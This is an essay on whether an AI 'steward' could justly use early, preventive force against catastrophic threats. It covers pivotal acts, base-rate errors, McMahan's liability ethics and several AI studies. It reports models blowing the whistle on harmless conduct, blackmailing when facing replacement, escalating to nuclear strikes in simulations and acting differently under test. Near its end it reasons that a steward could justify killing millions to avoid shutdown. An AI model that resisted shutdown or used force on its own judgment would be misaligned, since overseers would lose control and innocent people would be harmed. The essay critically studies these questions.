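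The threat of attack might discourage countries from racing to build AGI, even if no attack takes place. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the threat makes a large lead harder to reach, so countries have less to gain from racing. But this is a risky way to discourage a race, because Rendall and colleagues count war as one of a race's three great dangers, along with losing the race and losing control of the AI.

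### Bostrom on acting without proof

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the moral argument for early force in *Existential Risks* (2002), an essay on disasters that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. He wrote part of it before 11 September 2001. In his example, from nanotechnology, a laboratory has built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom. Designs for tiny self-copying devices that could destroy the biosphere are already on the internet, no defence is ready, and other laboratories will soon have the same machine.

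Bostrom would first ask every country to accept controls, and then put pressure on those that refused. If that failed, he thought a powerful state or coalition should use force, even before the other country had done anything violent. Waiting for a demonstration of the danger was not an option, he wrote, "because it might itself be the end." He argued that developing the technology without adequate controls must count as an act of aggression, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. The attackers should use no more force than necessary, and they might owe compensation to the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no blame.

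Bush used a similar argument in October 2002, when he said that final proof of Iraq's weapons might come as a mushroom cloud. The important difference in evidence is that Bostrom stipulated that the technology existed and that disaster would very probably follow if nobody acted, while the Bush administration assumed that Iraq had the weapons and never established that disaster was very probable without action.

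Bostrom (2019) developed the idea in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been harmless or mixed, but one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and did not fear punishment, there would be thousands of attackers.

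Bostrom concludes that protection against every such invention would require policing good enough to stop almost every attempt and an authority able to make states cooperate, and that the world has neither. In his most extreme version of the policing, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers. He also considers locking up anyone who seems more than 1 per cent likely to attempt mass destruction. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

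This applies the one per cent doctrine to individuals and counts the false positives openly. Bostrom does not endorse it. He says such systems could help tyrants and gives no overall verdict on whether they would be worth having. But he argues that they would have to exist before a dangerous recipe appeared online, because nobody could build them in the few hours or days afterwards.

### From pivotal acts to guardian AIs

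In Bostrom's two papers, governments would do most of the enforcing, though he noted in 2002 that superintelligence could reduce other risks and that a friendly one might even govern the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded MIRI, proposed something closer to a first strike by an AI. He uses "pivotal act" to mean a single large task that an AI performs to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* was burning every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. He said this illustrated how much power such an act requires and was not a plan he would choose.

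A pivotal act is supposed to happen once, and its supporters want an AI limited enough to perform it safely. The researcher Andrew Critch objects that merely planning one would make the AI race more dangerous. MIRI's draft treaty has the same goal as a pivotal act but leaves governments to decide when to use force.

Other proposals would keep the AI in operation. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel discussed an "AI Nanny", somewhat more intelligent than people and with worldwide surveillance, that would hold back dangerous technologies until humanity understood them better. It would have to hand over control within 200 years. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark described a much narrower "gatekeeper", an AI that would interfere only as much as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence.

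An AI could also help without using force. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would check a data centre and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing commercial or military secrets. Such an inspector would reduce the uncertainty that leads to preventive attacks and leave people to decide what to do. An AI steward, by contrast, could itself act on what it found.

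### The case for an AI steward

Societies usually learn about danger from accidents, but Bostrom's central point in 2002 was that this method is useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. Having survived so far is also weak evidence of safety, because if humanity had not survived, nobody would be around to notice.

The last chance to stop a threat safely may come long before anyone can see it. The time to stop an engineered pandemic might be when a student orders a piece of DNA, or when a laboratory decides to publish a method. By the time people fall ill, only bad choices may be left. Human institutions are slow to act even when the danger is obvious. Bostrom points out that the superpowers spent decades in fear of nuclear war and achieved only limited disarmament.

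Small risks also add up. If the chance of an unsurvivable catastrophe is 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of one within a century is about 39 per cent. A steward that prevented nine out of ten such catastrophes would reduce this to about 5 per cent. Luban argued that governments must not add up risks this way, but he was discussing a single rival, whose repeated restraint suggests that it has no plan to attack. One laboratory's restraint this year is little evidence of how a different laboratory will act next year.

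A steward might also be a better judge than a president of when to use force. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could be less subject to the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions in a crisis, and might help countries make binding commitments. If it could hold a rising power to its promises, a declining power would have less reason to start a preventive war. A steward with good aims would also have no election to win and no grudge against a dictator.

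On this view, refusing to build a steward is also risky, because it relies on every government, company and lone fanatic behaving well enough forever. Anyone who rejects the steward has to explain what else would prevent a disaster too severe to allow even once.

### How far this repeats the argument of 2002

Much of the reasoning is the same as the Bush administration's, so a steward's supporters could reuse much of Bush's West Point speech. In both cases, the argument is that the enemy gives no warning, deterrence fails, and a greater threat justifies acting earlier.

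The stakes are different, though. The United States would have survived a horrific nuclear attack on one of its cities and taken precautions against another, but humanity could not recover from extinction. This strengthens the case for acting early, but it also means that almost any war to prevent extinction would pass the expected-harm rule. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a war that killed 100,000 to prevent it would pass if the risk were above one in 80,000. Nobody has a method for telling a risk of one in 80,000 from one in eight million, so a steward that followed the rule could justify a war on the basis of a suspicion.

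The best reply is that a steward would have milder options. By March 2003 the US government had narrowed its choice to invading or backing down. A steward might cancel the DNA order, warn the laboratory's director or make a training run fail. If it delayed a harmless experiment by a month, the mistake would be small and could be corrected. Governments can do some of this too, as the milder measures in MAIM show, but a steward might do it in thousands of places at once. But to know where to intervene, it might need something like Bostrom's freedom tags, which would affect everyone. And if a determined government ignored the mild measures, the steward would have to give up or use force.

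The steward would also have no equals, so Luban's fear that rivals would claim the same right and race to strike first would not apply. But nobody could stop the steward or make it pay compensation when it was wrong.

It would not start out in that position, because someone has to build it first. Rivals would see a government or company building an AI more powerful than anything they had, and promising that its aims were good. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to sabotage that kind of project, and Article XII would allow them to bomb it.

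## Whether an AI steward could know enough to act early

A careful AI steward would have caught several of the mistakes about Iraq. With access to all the files, it could have matched the aluminium tubes to Iraq's rockets and traced most of the claims about biological weapons laboratories to one informant, probably within minutes.

But this would probably have made the 2002 estimate less confident without making it correct, because the files lacked the facts needed to settle the question. Jervis made the same argument about better human analysis.

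### What more intelligence would not supply

Iraq had kept poor records of destroying its weapons, so even a very capable AI steward could not have found full documentation that they were gone. More surveillance might have reinforced the mistaken belief that Iraq still had them, because some of the generals whose messages the steward read would have sincerely believed it too.

A steward would also need to know what a ruler intends to do. The standard is McMahan's imagined "intentionometer", a device that detects intentions infallibly. Used on Saddam in March 2003, it would presumably have shown that he wanted to rearm once sanctions ended but had no plan to attack the United States. That finding would have badly weakened the case for war.

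But even a perfect intentionometer detects only intentions that already exist. Saddam had probably not decided what he would do with weapons he might have in 2010, and someone else might have been in power by then. A steward that acts years ahead has to forecast decisions that nobody has made yet. The earlier it acts, the fewer intentions there are to detect, and a student who orders a piece of DNA may have no plan at all.

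People also behave differently when they know they are being watched. Plotters could learn which purchases raise an alarm and spread them over several suppliers. A government without weapons might hint that it had some to frighten a neighbour, and if the ruler told his own generals the same story, their phone calls would seem to confirm it. A system that infers intentions from behaviour, rather than reading them directly as an intentionometer would, might be misled by such tactics, and its targets may have AI systems of their own to help them deceive it.

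### One guilty group in a million

Suppose that a million groups, such as laboratories, companies or extremist cells, could cause a catastrophe and that one of them is planning to. The steward has a detector that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, whether a group is guilty or innocent.

The detector will almost certainly flag the guilty group. It will also wrongly flag one in a thousand of the 999,999 innocent groups, or about 1,000. So about 1,000 of the 1,001 flagged groups are innocent, even though the detector is hardly ever wrong about any particular group.

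Catching the guilty more reliably would barely change this. What matters is how often the detector is wrong about the innocent:

| How often it flags an innocent group | False alarms per million groups | Chance that a flagged group is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 99% |

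A flag therefore indicates probable guilt only if the detector's false-positive rate is at least a thousand times lower than in the example. To be 99 per cent sure of guilt before using force, the steward would need a rate 100,000 times lower than in the example.

If a second detector were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, applying it to the 1,001 flagged groups would clear all but about one of the innocent ones, leaving roughly even odds that a group still flagged was building a weapon. But innocent groups usually set off an alarm for a reason. A vaccine laboratory may order the same DNA as someone building a weapon, and a second detector that checks the same orders will flag it again. If half of the false alarms recur, 500 innocent groups remain. A steward that treated the second test as independent would be counting one source twice, as the analysts did with Iraq.

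More frequent testing could also do harm. If the steward tested every group weekly and treated any single flag as grounds to act, it would flag about 5 per cent of innocent groups (1 − 0.999⁵²) each year, or about 51,000.

Even confirming that a detector was good enough would be hard. If it raised no false alarms in three million tests on groups known to be innocent, that would only just support a false-alarm rate below one in a million, because a detector with exactly that rate would pass the same trial about 5 per cent of the time. Its ability to detect real plotters would also be hard to test, because there are hardly any known plotters of a global catastrophe.

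The example understates how reliable the steward's flags could be, because it screens everybody. If investigators had already narrowed the field to suspects of whom one in ten was guilty, a flag from the original detector would be correct about 99 per cent of the time. Hostile governments with secret weapons programmes are closer to that situation. But nobody has a long record of past catastrophes from which to estimate a figure like one in ten.

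### Early action hides its own mistakes

The mistake about Iraq came to light only because armies occupied the country and a team searched it. A steward that cancelled a DNA order or made a training run fail would often have nothing to search. If it stopped 1,000 groups and no catastrophe followed, the outcome would look the same whether it had foiled one plot or none.

A steward that acted early would have trouble learning whether its predictions were right, because acting on a prediction prevents the event that would have tested it. Banks have a mild version of this problem, since they never discover which of the applicants they turned down would have repaid. If the steward's designers counted every quiet year as a success, its false alarms would look like successes too, and training on that record could make it flag more and more groups.

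A bank can lend to a few doubtful applicants and see whether they repay. The steward could similarly leave some flagged groups alone and watch them when the threat is minor, but it could hardly do so when the threat is a possible pandemic.

An AI steward could also choose actions that preserve the evidence, such as delaying an order while people investigate the laboratory that placed it. The investigation would expose many of the steward's mistakes when it suspected a well-advanced plot. At a very early stage, though, a future plotter and a harmless student may have done exactly the same things, in which case no investigation could establish whether the steward was right.

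### AI against the best human forecasters

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about current events nearly as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and chance could easily explain the remaining gap. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

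A second comparison is with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms. These questions often require judgement about one-off events.

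Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, disputed this in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute was comparing steadily improving AI with human forecasts from 2024. The institute had listed that among its caveats. The objection is fair for ForecastBench but weaker for the Metaculus result, where the professionals were forecasting that same summer.

Some sceptics of AI forecasting have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his earlier view that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, noting that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest that August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard is public.

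It would therefore be unwise to reject a steward on the grounds that machines forecast badly, but the results are much less informative about distant catastrophes. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest time horizons. Matching the best human forecasters is also a low standard here, because they have not shown that they can predict which government will start a war in ten years.

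Another limitation is that ForecastBench's scoring barely penalizes overestimating the chance of a very rare event. It uses a version of the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). If an event has a true chance of one in a million, forecasts of "one in a million" and "one in a thousand" will differ by only about 0.000001 in average score. Yet if the event would kill 100 million people, the first forecast implies 100 expected deaths and the second implies 100,000, which under the expected-harm rule could be the difference between doing nothing and going to war.

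### Models that reported harmless conduct

Good forecasts would not help much if a steward acted on suspicion anyway. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Petri, a tool for finding bad behaviour in AI systems. One model invents a situation, a second acts in it, and a third grades what the second did. Anthropic tried it on 14 leading models, using 111 starting instructions.

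In one group of tests, the models worked as agents inside fictional organisations and found apparent misconduct. According to The Decoder, they sometimes tried to blow the whistle even when the conduct was explicitly harmless, such as discharging clean water into the ocean. Their decisions depended heavily on how much autonomy they had and how involved the organisation's leaders were. The researchers suggested that the models were often responding to familiar story cues without working out whether anyone would be hurt.

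A steward might make a similar mistake. A company that secretly pumps something into the sea looks like a scandal, much as a dictator who had used poison gas and obstructed inspectors looked as if he had something to hide. The tests show that models can make this error, but they are a poor guide to how often it would happen in real work. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that the results of such audits can depend on what context testers give the model that invents the situations. A model may also behave differently when it realises it is being tested.

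These tendencies can also change. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, had a model write its own ethical dilemmas and trained it on them. The model's rate of unethical actions fell from 79.1 to 3.8 per cent in separate tests, where an AI agent facing replacement could blackmail someone, leak information or let someone die. Those tests concern an agent that harms others for its own ends, so the training might not correct misplaced suspicion. In 2026 Anthropic also reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but it still found concerning behaviour in a wider range of simulated jobs.

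### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model made a concession.

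In every game about a shift in power, models argued for preventive action before the balance moved against them. This was partly because players were told in their instructions that the opportunity might not come again. Deadlines had a similar effect. In games without a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time, but with one it escalated much further and won three-quarters of the time. A steward that thinks it is about to lose its last chance to stop a threat would also face a deadline.

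The models often predicted one another's moves well but were wrong when it mattered most. In one game, GPT-5.2 repeatedly threatened stronger action than it took. Google's Gemini noticed this and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear strike. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and it turned this strike into all-out nuclear war. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and the other side could not tell them from deliberate attacks.

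Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The states were fictional, nobody could die, and a player that backed down was likely to lose, so the game encouraged aggression.

Models were more cautious when asked for advice in a different format. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios to eight models, five times each. When asked how strongly to intervene against another country's nuclear programme, every model chose the middle option in most of its answers, and none chose the strongest option more than 9 per cent of the time.

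The answers varied from run to run, however. All five runs agreed on only 63 per cent of those questions, and on 43 per cent of the questions about escalating a crisis. In 24 per cent of the escalation cases, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

A steward could reduce this random variation by asking itself the same question a hundred times and averaging the answers, but that would not remove a bias that appears every time. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of their answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in strategy or a prejudice acquired in training, and Jensen and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their study design.

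Both studies tested particular models in written exercises, so a far more capable system might make none of these errors. Designers can still learn from the failures what to look for. A perfect score would be limited evidence of how a system would perform in practice, because a more capable model may be better at recognising a test, and a real plot may differ from the invented ones in ways that nobody has thought of.

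### What a steward could do that Washington did not

The steward's supporters can accept all of this and still argue that it would have advantages no government has had. It could watch far more of the world at once, and it would have no career or election to protect. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) notes that AI systems work without the social and economic pressures that give human experts conflicts of interest. A steward would have had no reason to announce in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" about Iraq's weapons and then defend that statement.

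But training can create its own pressures. If designers penalize a missed catastrophe much more heavily than a false alarm, the steward will overestimate threats, as American analysts did after underestimating Iraq before 1991.

Lange also warns that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that help us notice when an expert is going wrong. He argues that people should defer to a reliable AI by default, but not if the question lies outside the area in which it has proved reliable, if it makes systematic errors, if an equally reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence that it may not have considered. The first exception would apply to a steward's forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe several years away, because the steward could not have proved itself reliable on such questions.

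The steward could at least state calibrated odds, meaning that about one in ten of the events it calls 10 per cent likely happen. Honest odds would have improved the debate in 2002. But calibration alone would not show that the steward could identify threats. If one group in a million were guilty, a steward that gave every group a one-in-a-million chance of guilt would be perfectly calibrated but could not identify the guilty one. Nobody could check the steward's calibration on threats it had already stopped.

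The steward's best advantage is that it could begin with small, reversible steps and learn from them. A flag that means a 0.1 per cent chance of guilt is far too weak to justify an attack, but it may justify a visit from an inspector. Suppose a visit clears 99 of every 100 innocent groups and never clears the guilty one. Of the 1,001 flagged groups, about ten innocent ones would remain, along with the guilty one. If an independent audit of their materials worked equally well, a group that failed it would be about 91 per cent likely to be guilty. The steward would have reached that level of confidence without using force, and the visits would have shown it which of its alarms were false.

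This is a strong answer to much of the evidential objection. The inspections in Iraq were meant to work in roughly this way, but the United States cut them short in March 2003 because it thought waiting was too dangerous. A steward might reach the same conclusion. Visits can warn the guilty, and a powerful state can refuse them. If the plotters need a week and the audit takes a month, the steward will have to decide after the first visit, with eleven suspects, ten of them innocent. If the suspects are laboratories, it could close all eleven for a month and compensate the innocent ones, but it could not do that to eleven nuclear-armed governments.

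## Whether an AI steward's early action could be just

Accurate forecasts alone would not justify what an AI steward did to the people it stopped. If it closed eleven laboratories because one was building a weapon, it would harm the people in the other ten, who had done nothing wrong. Perfect forecasts would let it spare those ten, but it would still face the harder case of a researcher who will cause a catastrophe in six years and has no plan to do so today.

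### Stopping people who have done nothing yet

Suppose a student orders a piece of DNA for an ordinary project. In six years, after joining a violent cult, he will use what he learned to build a weapon. Today he is like the five-year-old in McMahan's Future Killer Case, who has dangerous genes but has made no choice by which he could forfeit his protection from harm. The steward might be right to stop the student, but it would still wrong him. McMahan adds that locking the boy up might be best for the boy too, since a parent would not want him to become a murderer. Stopping the student might likewise be best for him, especially if he loses only a parcel of DNA.

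In a later essay, McMahan argues that merely considering a murder can make someone liable to preventive force. If the person's deliberation raises the victim's risk of death from almost nothing to 10 per cent, and nobody will have another chance to intervene, that person should bear the harm involved in removing the risk. McMahan says the point has no practical use, because nobody can detect an intention that has no outward sign. An AI steward that read private messages might detect some of these intentions, which would give the principle practical consequences. If it stopped people at a 10 per cent risk, nine out of ten of them would never have killed anyone.

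Many of the researchers a steward stopped would mean no harm. In McMahan's closest example, a careful driver is on her way to the cinema when a freak event sends her car towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing her. McMahan thinks this is permissible because she chose an activity with a small, known risk of killing someone, though he accepts that not everyone agrees.

By the same reasoning, a careful virologist might be liable to preventive action because she chose to work with dangerous viruses. Unlike the driver, she may have a good moral reason for her work, such as developing a vaccine. Discussing soldiers who enlist for noble reasons, McMahan argues that a choice protects someone from liability only if it was right given all the facts, not just the evidence available at the time. If the virologist's work will in fact cause a pandemic, she is not to blame but may still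 be liable.

This argument is most convincing if the danger is an accident in the virologist's own laboratory. If a stranger will instead steal her method and misuse it, she will do nothing further to cause the harm. McMahan holds soldiers liable partly because they would themselves obey an order to fight, but she does not meet that condition. The steward would have a much better case for stopping the stranger, if it could find him.

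A government can also make itself look dangerous when it is not. McMahan compares this to a case in which an actor is hired to give a horror film fan a realistic fright, and the terrified fan shoots him. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the actor lost his protection against being killed, since he threatened nobody. But he suggests that soldiers who knowingly make themselves look dangerous may have less ground for complaint. That might apply to a ruler who hints that he has secret weapons, but it does not apply to his subjects, or to a vaccine laboratory that happens to order the same DNA a terrorist would order.

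### What the steward would owe them

Someone who intervenes justifiably may still owe compensation to the people harmed. McMahan imagines a man in a diabetic coma who will die unless someone steals insulin for him from a person with plenty. The theft is right, but the thief owes the owner compensation. McMahan adds that it might be fairer for the diabetic to pay, because he benefits. Everyone benefits when a steward prevents a pandemic, so the public should probably compensate the people the steward stopped.

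For example, if the steward delayed work at 1,001 laboratories for a month and each lost $100,000, compensating them all would cost about $100 million. The one guilty laboratory would receive money it did not deserve, but the other thousand would not have to prove their innocence to be compensated. Money would be a poorer remedy for a scientist whom the steward barred from her field for life, and she might also need help starting another career.

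The steward would also owe people an explanation. If it secretly sabotages a laboratory's equipment, researchers who blame bad luck cannot claim compensation or challenge the decision. Secret sabotage therefore conflicts with giving people what they are owed, even when it does less damage than an open order to stop.

A steward might act on good evidence and still be mistaken. McMahan thinks such a mistake can be blameless, but he doubts that good evidence alone removes the liability to defensive force of the person who acts on it. A harmless laboratory could therefore have a right to resist the steward by proportionate means, such as disconnecting its machines. That right might be of very little use against a steward far more capable than anyone else.

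### Acting without killing

McMahan's case against preventive war is mainly about deliberate killing. He allows killing people who are not liable to be killed only when it saves substantially more people. The deaths in a preventive war are nearly certain and the attack it is meant to prevent is not, so he thinks only "near-apocalyptic" harms could be large enough to justify one. A steward that cancelled a DNA order or disabled a machine would usually kill nobody, so it could justify acting against much smaller dangers.

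Such measures can still be a use of force. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, counts as forcible any method that violates private property or the norms of public communication, including hacking and using tiny robots to destroy hardware without directly hurting anyone. A company that sells DNA may turn down an order, but a steward that breaks into the company's computers to cancel the order coerces the company as well as the customer.

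Mild measures can also kill people indirectly, as the embargo on Iraq did. Suppose one of the laboratories the steward delays is a month from finishing a vaccine that will save 10,000 lives a year. A one-month delay will cause about 830 deaths, and the steward's designers might never connect them with a cancelled order.

Gentler options make it easier for the steward to justify its action as proportionate, but harder to justify harsh action as necessary. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would kill a million people, which amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. An inspection would cut the chance to 0.05 per cent, and closing the laboratory would cut it to 0.04 per cent. The steward cannot cite all 10,000 expected deaths to justify closure, because the inspection would prevent nearly all of them. It has to show that closure is justified by the further reduction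 of 0.01 percentage points, which would prevent another 100 expected deaths.

A very capable steward would also have less need to act early. A reader of Critch's essay suggested that a safe AI could make people more resilient, for example by deploying vaccines, or could shut down another AI only once that AI tried to harm people. If a steward could design and distribute a vaccine within days, it could wait until there were signs of an attack, when a government would already be too late. It would still have to act early against a threat that could outpace it, such as another AI of similar ability. But supporters who assume that a steward could stop almost anything cannot also assume that it must always act years ahead.

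### One chance in 80,000

The necessity requirement becomes much weaker when the feared disaster is extinction. If the laboratory in the example could kill all eight billion people, the extra 0.01 of a percentage point would mean 800,000 expected deaths. The expected-harm rule would then permit the steward to close the laboratory even if the closure killed thousands.

The threshold for an action that would kill 100,000 people was 1 in 80,000. McMahan's requirement that the people saved substantially outnumber those killed would raise it to 1 in 8,000 if "substantially" means ten to one, or to 1 in 800 if it means a hundred to one. No one can forecast an unprecedented catastrophe precisely enough to apply even the 1 in 800 threshold.

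A steward could also do enormous harm while following the rule. If it acted against a thousand separate threats, each with a probability just over the 1 in 80,000 threshold, it would kill 100 million people, and the chance that any of the threats was real would be about 1.2 per cent.

Defenders of this kind of reasoning say that high stakes should change what people do. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that effects on the far future should often decide our choices, hold that when the stakes are very high, "one ought to choose a near-best option". They restrict this to cases without serious side-constraints (moral limits such as the ban on killing innocent people). *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls their principle extremely modest and points out that moderate moral theories allow even the most serious constraints to be overridden in some cases.

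Greaves and MacAskill's principle therefore does not by itself permit a steward to kill innocent people, though a moderate theory might. Many people would accept some innocent deaths to prevent the certain extinction of humanity, but it does not follow that they should accept 100,000 deaths to remove a 1 in 80,000 chance of extinction.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting a broader version of the principle, on which high stakes make moral constraints insignificant and people should simply do whatever is best. Heikkinen finds that the principle also conflicts with moral views that limit how far many people's smaller claims can add up to outweigh one person's larger claim. On a strict view of this kind, the claim of a person whom the steward will kill outweighs the claims of any number of people who would each only avoid a 1 in 80,000 risk. Heikkinen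 thinks supporters of Greaves and MacAskill's position would do better to argue against these views than to try to accommodate them.

The strict view is hard to accept, because it could also forbid killing one person to remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction, which represents 80 million expected deaths. But it draws attention to who bears the harm. If the 100,000 deaths fell at random across the world, each person's risk from the action would be 1 in 80,000, the same as the risk from the threat. If they all fell in a country of 25 million people, everyone there would face a 1 in 250 risk, 320 times as high, to make everyone else safer.

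The simple calculation also leaves out the chance that the action itself causes a disaster as bad as extinction. A strike on a powerful country's laboratories might start a nuclear war. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of Bostrom's ideas about policing, also counts mass surveillance and totalitarianism as risks on an astronomical scale.

If *p* is the chance of extinction without the action and *r* is the chance that the action causes an equally bad disaster, the rule becomes

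(*p* − *r*) × 8 billion > 100,000.

The steward would therefore need to know that *p* exceeds *r* by at least 1 in 80,000, not only that *p* is above that figure. For a war, *r* might easily be larger than *p*. For a month's delay to a DNA order, *r* is close to zero and the direct harm is small, so even a weak suspicion could be enough. High stakes are a good reason for many mild precautions, but a much weaker reason for drastic action on a slight suspicion.

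### Fear of a steward before it exists

Luban's fear that rivals would race to strike first would not apply to a steward with no equals, though its builders would still have rivals while building it.

Critch's objection concerns this earlier period. He was writing about AI companies that intended to use their AI to shut down everyone else's projects. He argued that the intention alone would do harm, because staff would leave and talk, and other companies would learn that a competitor was willing to destroy their property. Those companies would then race harder and take more risks to avoid being at its mercy. The company planning the shutdown would also feel pressure to use its AI quickly, before anyone could stop it or prepare a defence.

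Critch objects to an AI company planning to act alone in shutting down dangerous AI, but not to humanity having some way to do so in an emergency. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that several states and companies could each build part of a defence, such as a network of devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers running rogue AI.

Yudkowsky asked in reply what violence Critch would use against countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that a vague plan only sounds gentler. Another reader asked what the network would do if it were based in the United States and believed, perhaps wrongly, that a rogue AI was in China.

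Yudkowsky is right that sharing the work does not remove the coercion. Sharing it may still reduce the fear, because participating countries would know what the others were building and could refuse to supply their own piece. Critics also doubt that governments would cooperate in time, because governments have not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. That is a good reason to worry about Critch's alternative, but it does not show that rivals would tolerate a company or country acting alone.

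### Could its builders offer reassurance?

In February 2026, Patell and Guest examined how a country could convince others, before gaining decisive power through AI, that it would not threaten their survival. They wrote about the United States, but a steward's builders would face a similar problem.

A government's sacrifices would do little to show whether it is peaceful. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 from dominance and lose 20 from a preventive attack, and a sacrifice of 10 would persuade its rivals not to attack. It would give up the 10 and wait for its chance to dominate. A peaceful government would make the same sacrifice, so its rivals could not tell the two apart.

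A penalty for breaking a promise would work better, but in this example it would have to be worth at least 100. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many of the country's AI chips abroad. The country could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the country attacked anyone. But a country with decisive power might be able to take the chips back by force.

They also discuss more speculative measures:

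- **Defensive weapons:** the country could build weapons that can fire only after someone else has attacked.
- **Automatic penalties:** a system could disable important equipment if it detected that the country had struck first. Someone might fool it with false evidence, and a false alarm could be disastrous.
- **Limits on the AI:** developers could train it to respect other countries' sovereignty, though current training methods are not reliable enough to guarantee this.

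Rivals would also need to know that the country had no hidden AI without these limits and that the known AI would not help build an unrestricted successor.

These measures suit a country that promises never to strike first, but they are much harder to combine with a steward meant to act before anyone has attacked. If its weapons could fire only in response to an attack, it could not use them to stop a threat that was still years away. If it always respected sovereignty, it could not disable a laboratory in a country that refused to cooperate. A steward limited to warnings, delays and inspections that governments had agreed to could accept both restrictions and would be easier to trust. But its builders would have to accept that a determined government might sometimes defy it.

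### Who could hold the steward to account?

The Nuremberg judges did not accept that Germany alone could decide whether it had needed to invade Norway. An AI steward would decide for itself whether a threat was real and whether milder means would fail. It would also have to judge whether people should be able to switch it off, a question that directly involves it.

In the earlier example, the risk of extinction is 0.5 per cent a year and the steward prevents nine out of ten extinctions. Switching it off for a month would raise the risk by about 0.04 of a percentage point, or three million expected deaths. The expected-harm rule would therefore allow it to kill nearly three million people to stay switched on. Confidence in its own usefulness would be enough to lead it to this conclusion, even if it had no desire to survive for its own sake. A firm rule that it must always accept a shutdown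 would prevent this, though people might then switch it off at the wrong moment.

Penalties after the event would have little effect on an AI steward. Buchanan and Keohane's scheme relies on taking money or influence from governments that were wrong, and a steward might not want either. Patell and Guest point out that even a country could escape such penalties if AI made it powerful enough to stop depending on others. Koh's driver who runs a red light can plead necessity afterwards because a court could convict him.

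People could still require the steward to record its reasons before it acted, so that investigators could compare them with what happened. That would expose some mistakes but would not by itself stop the steward from repeating them. To prevent that, people would need to be able to retrain it or shut it down, which would be possible only while it was unable or unwilling to resist.

The people who built the steward and gave it power would be easier to hold responsible than the steward. Like McMahan's driver, they would have chosen an activity with a known risk of harming innocent people, and unlike the steward, they would have money, careers and liberty to lose. If they handed over control irreversibly, punishing them would not get it back, so other people would have to challenge the decision before the handover.
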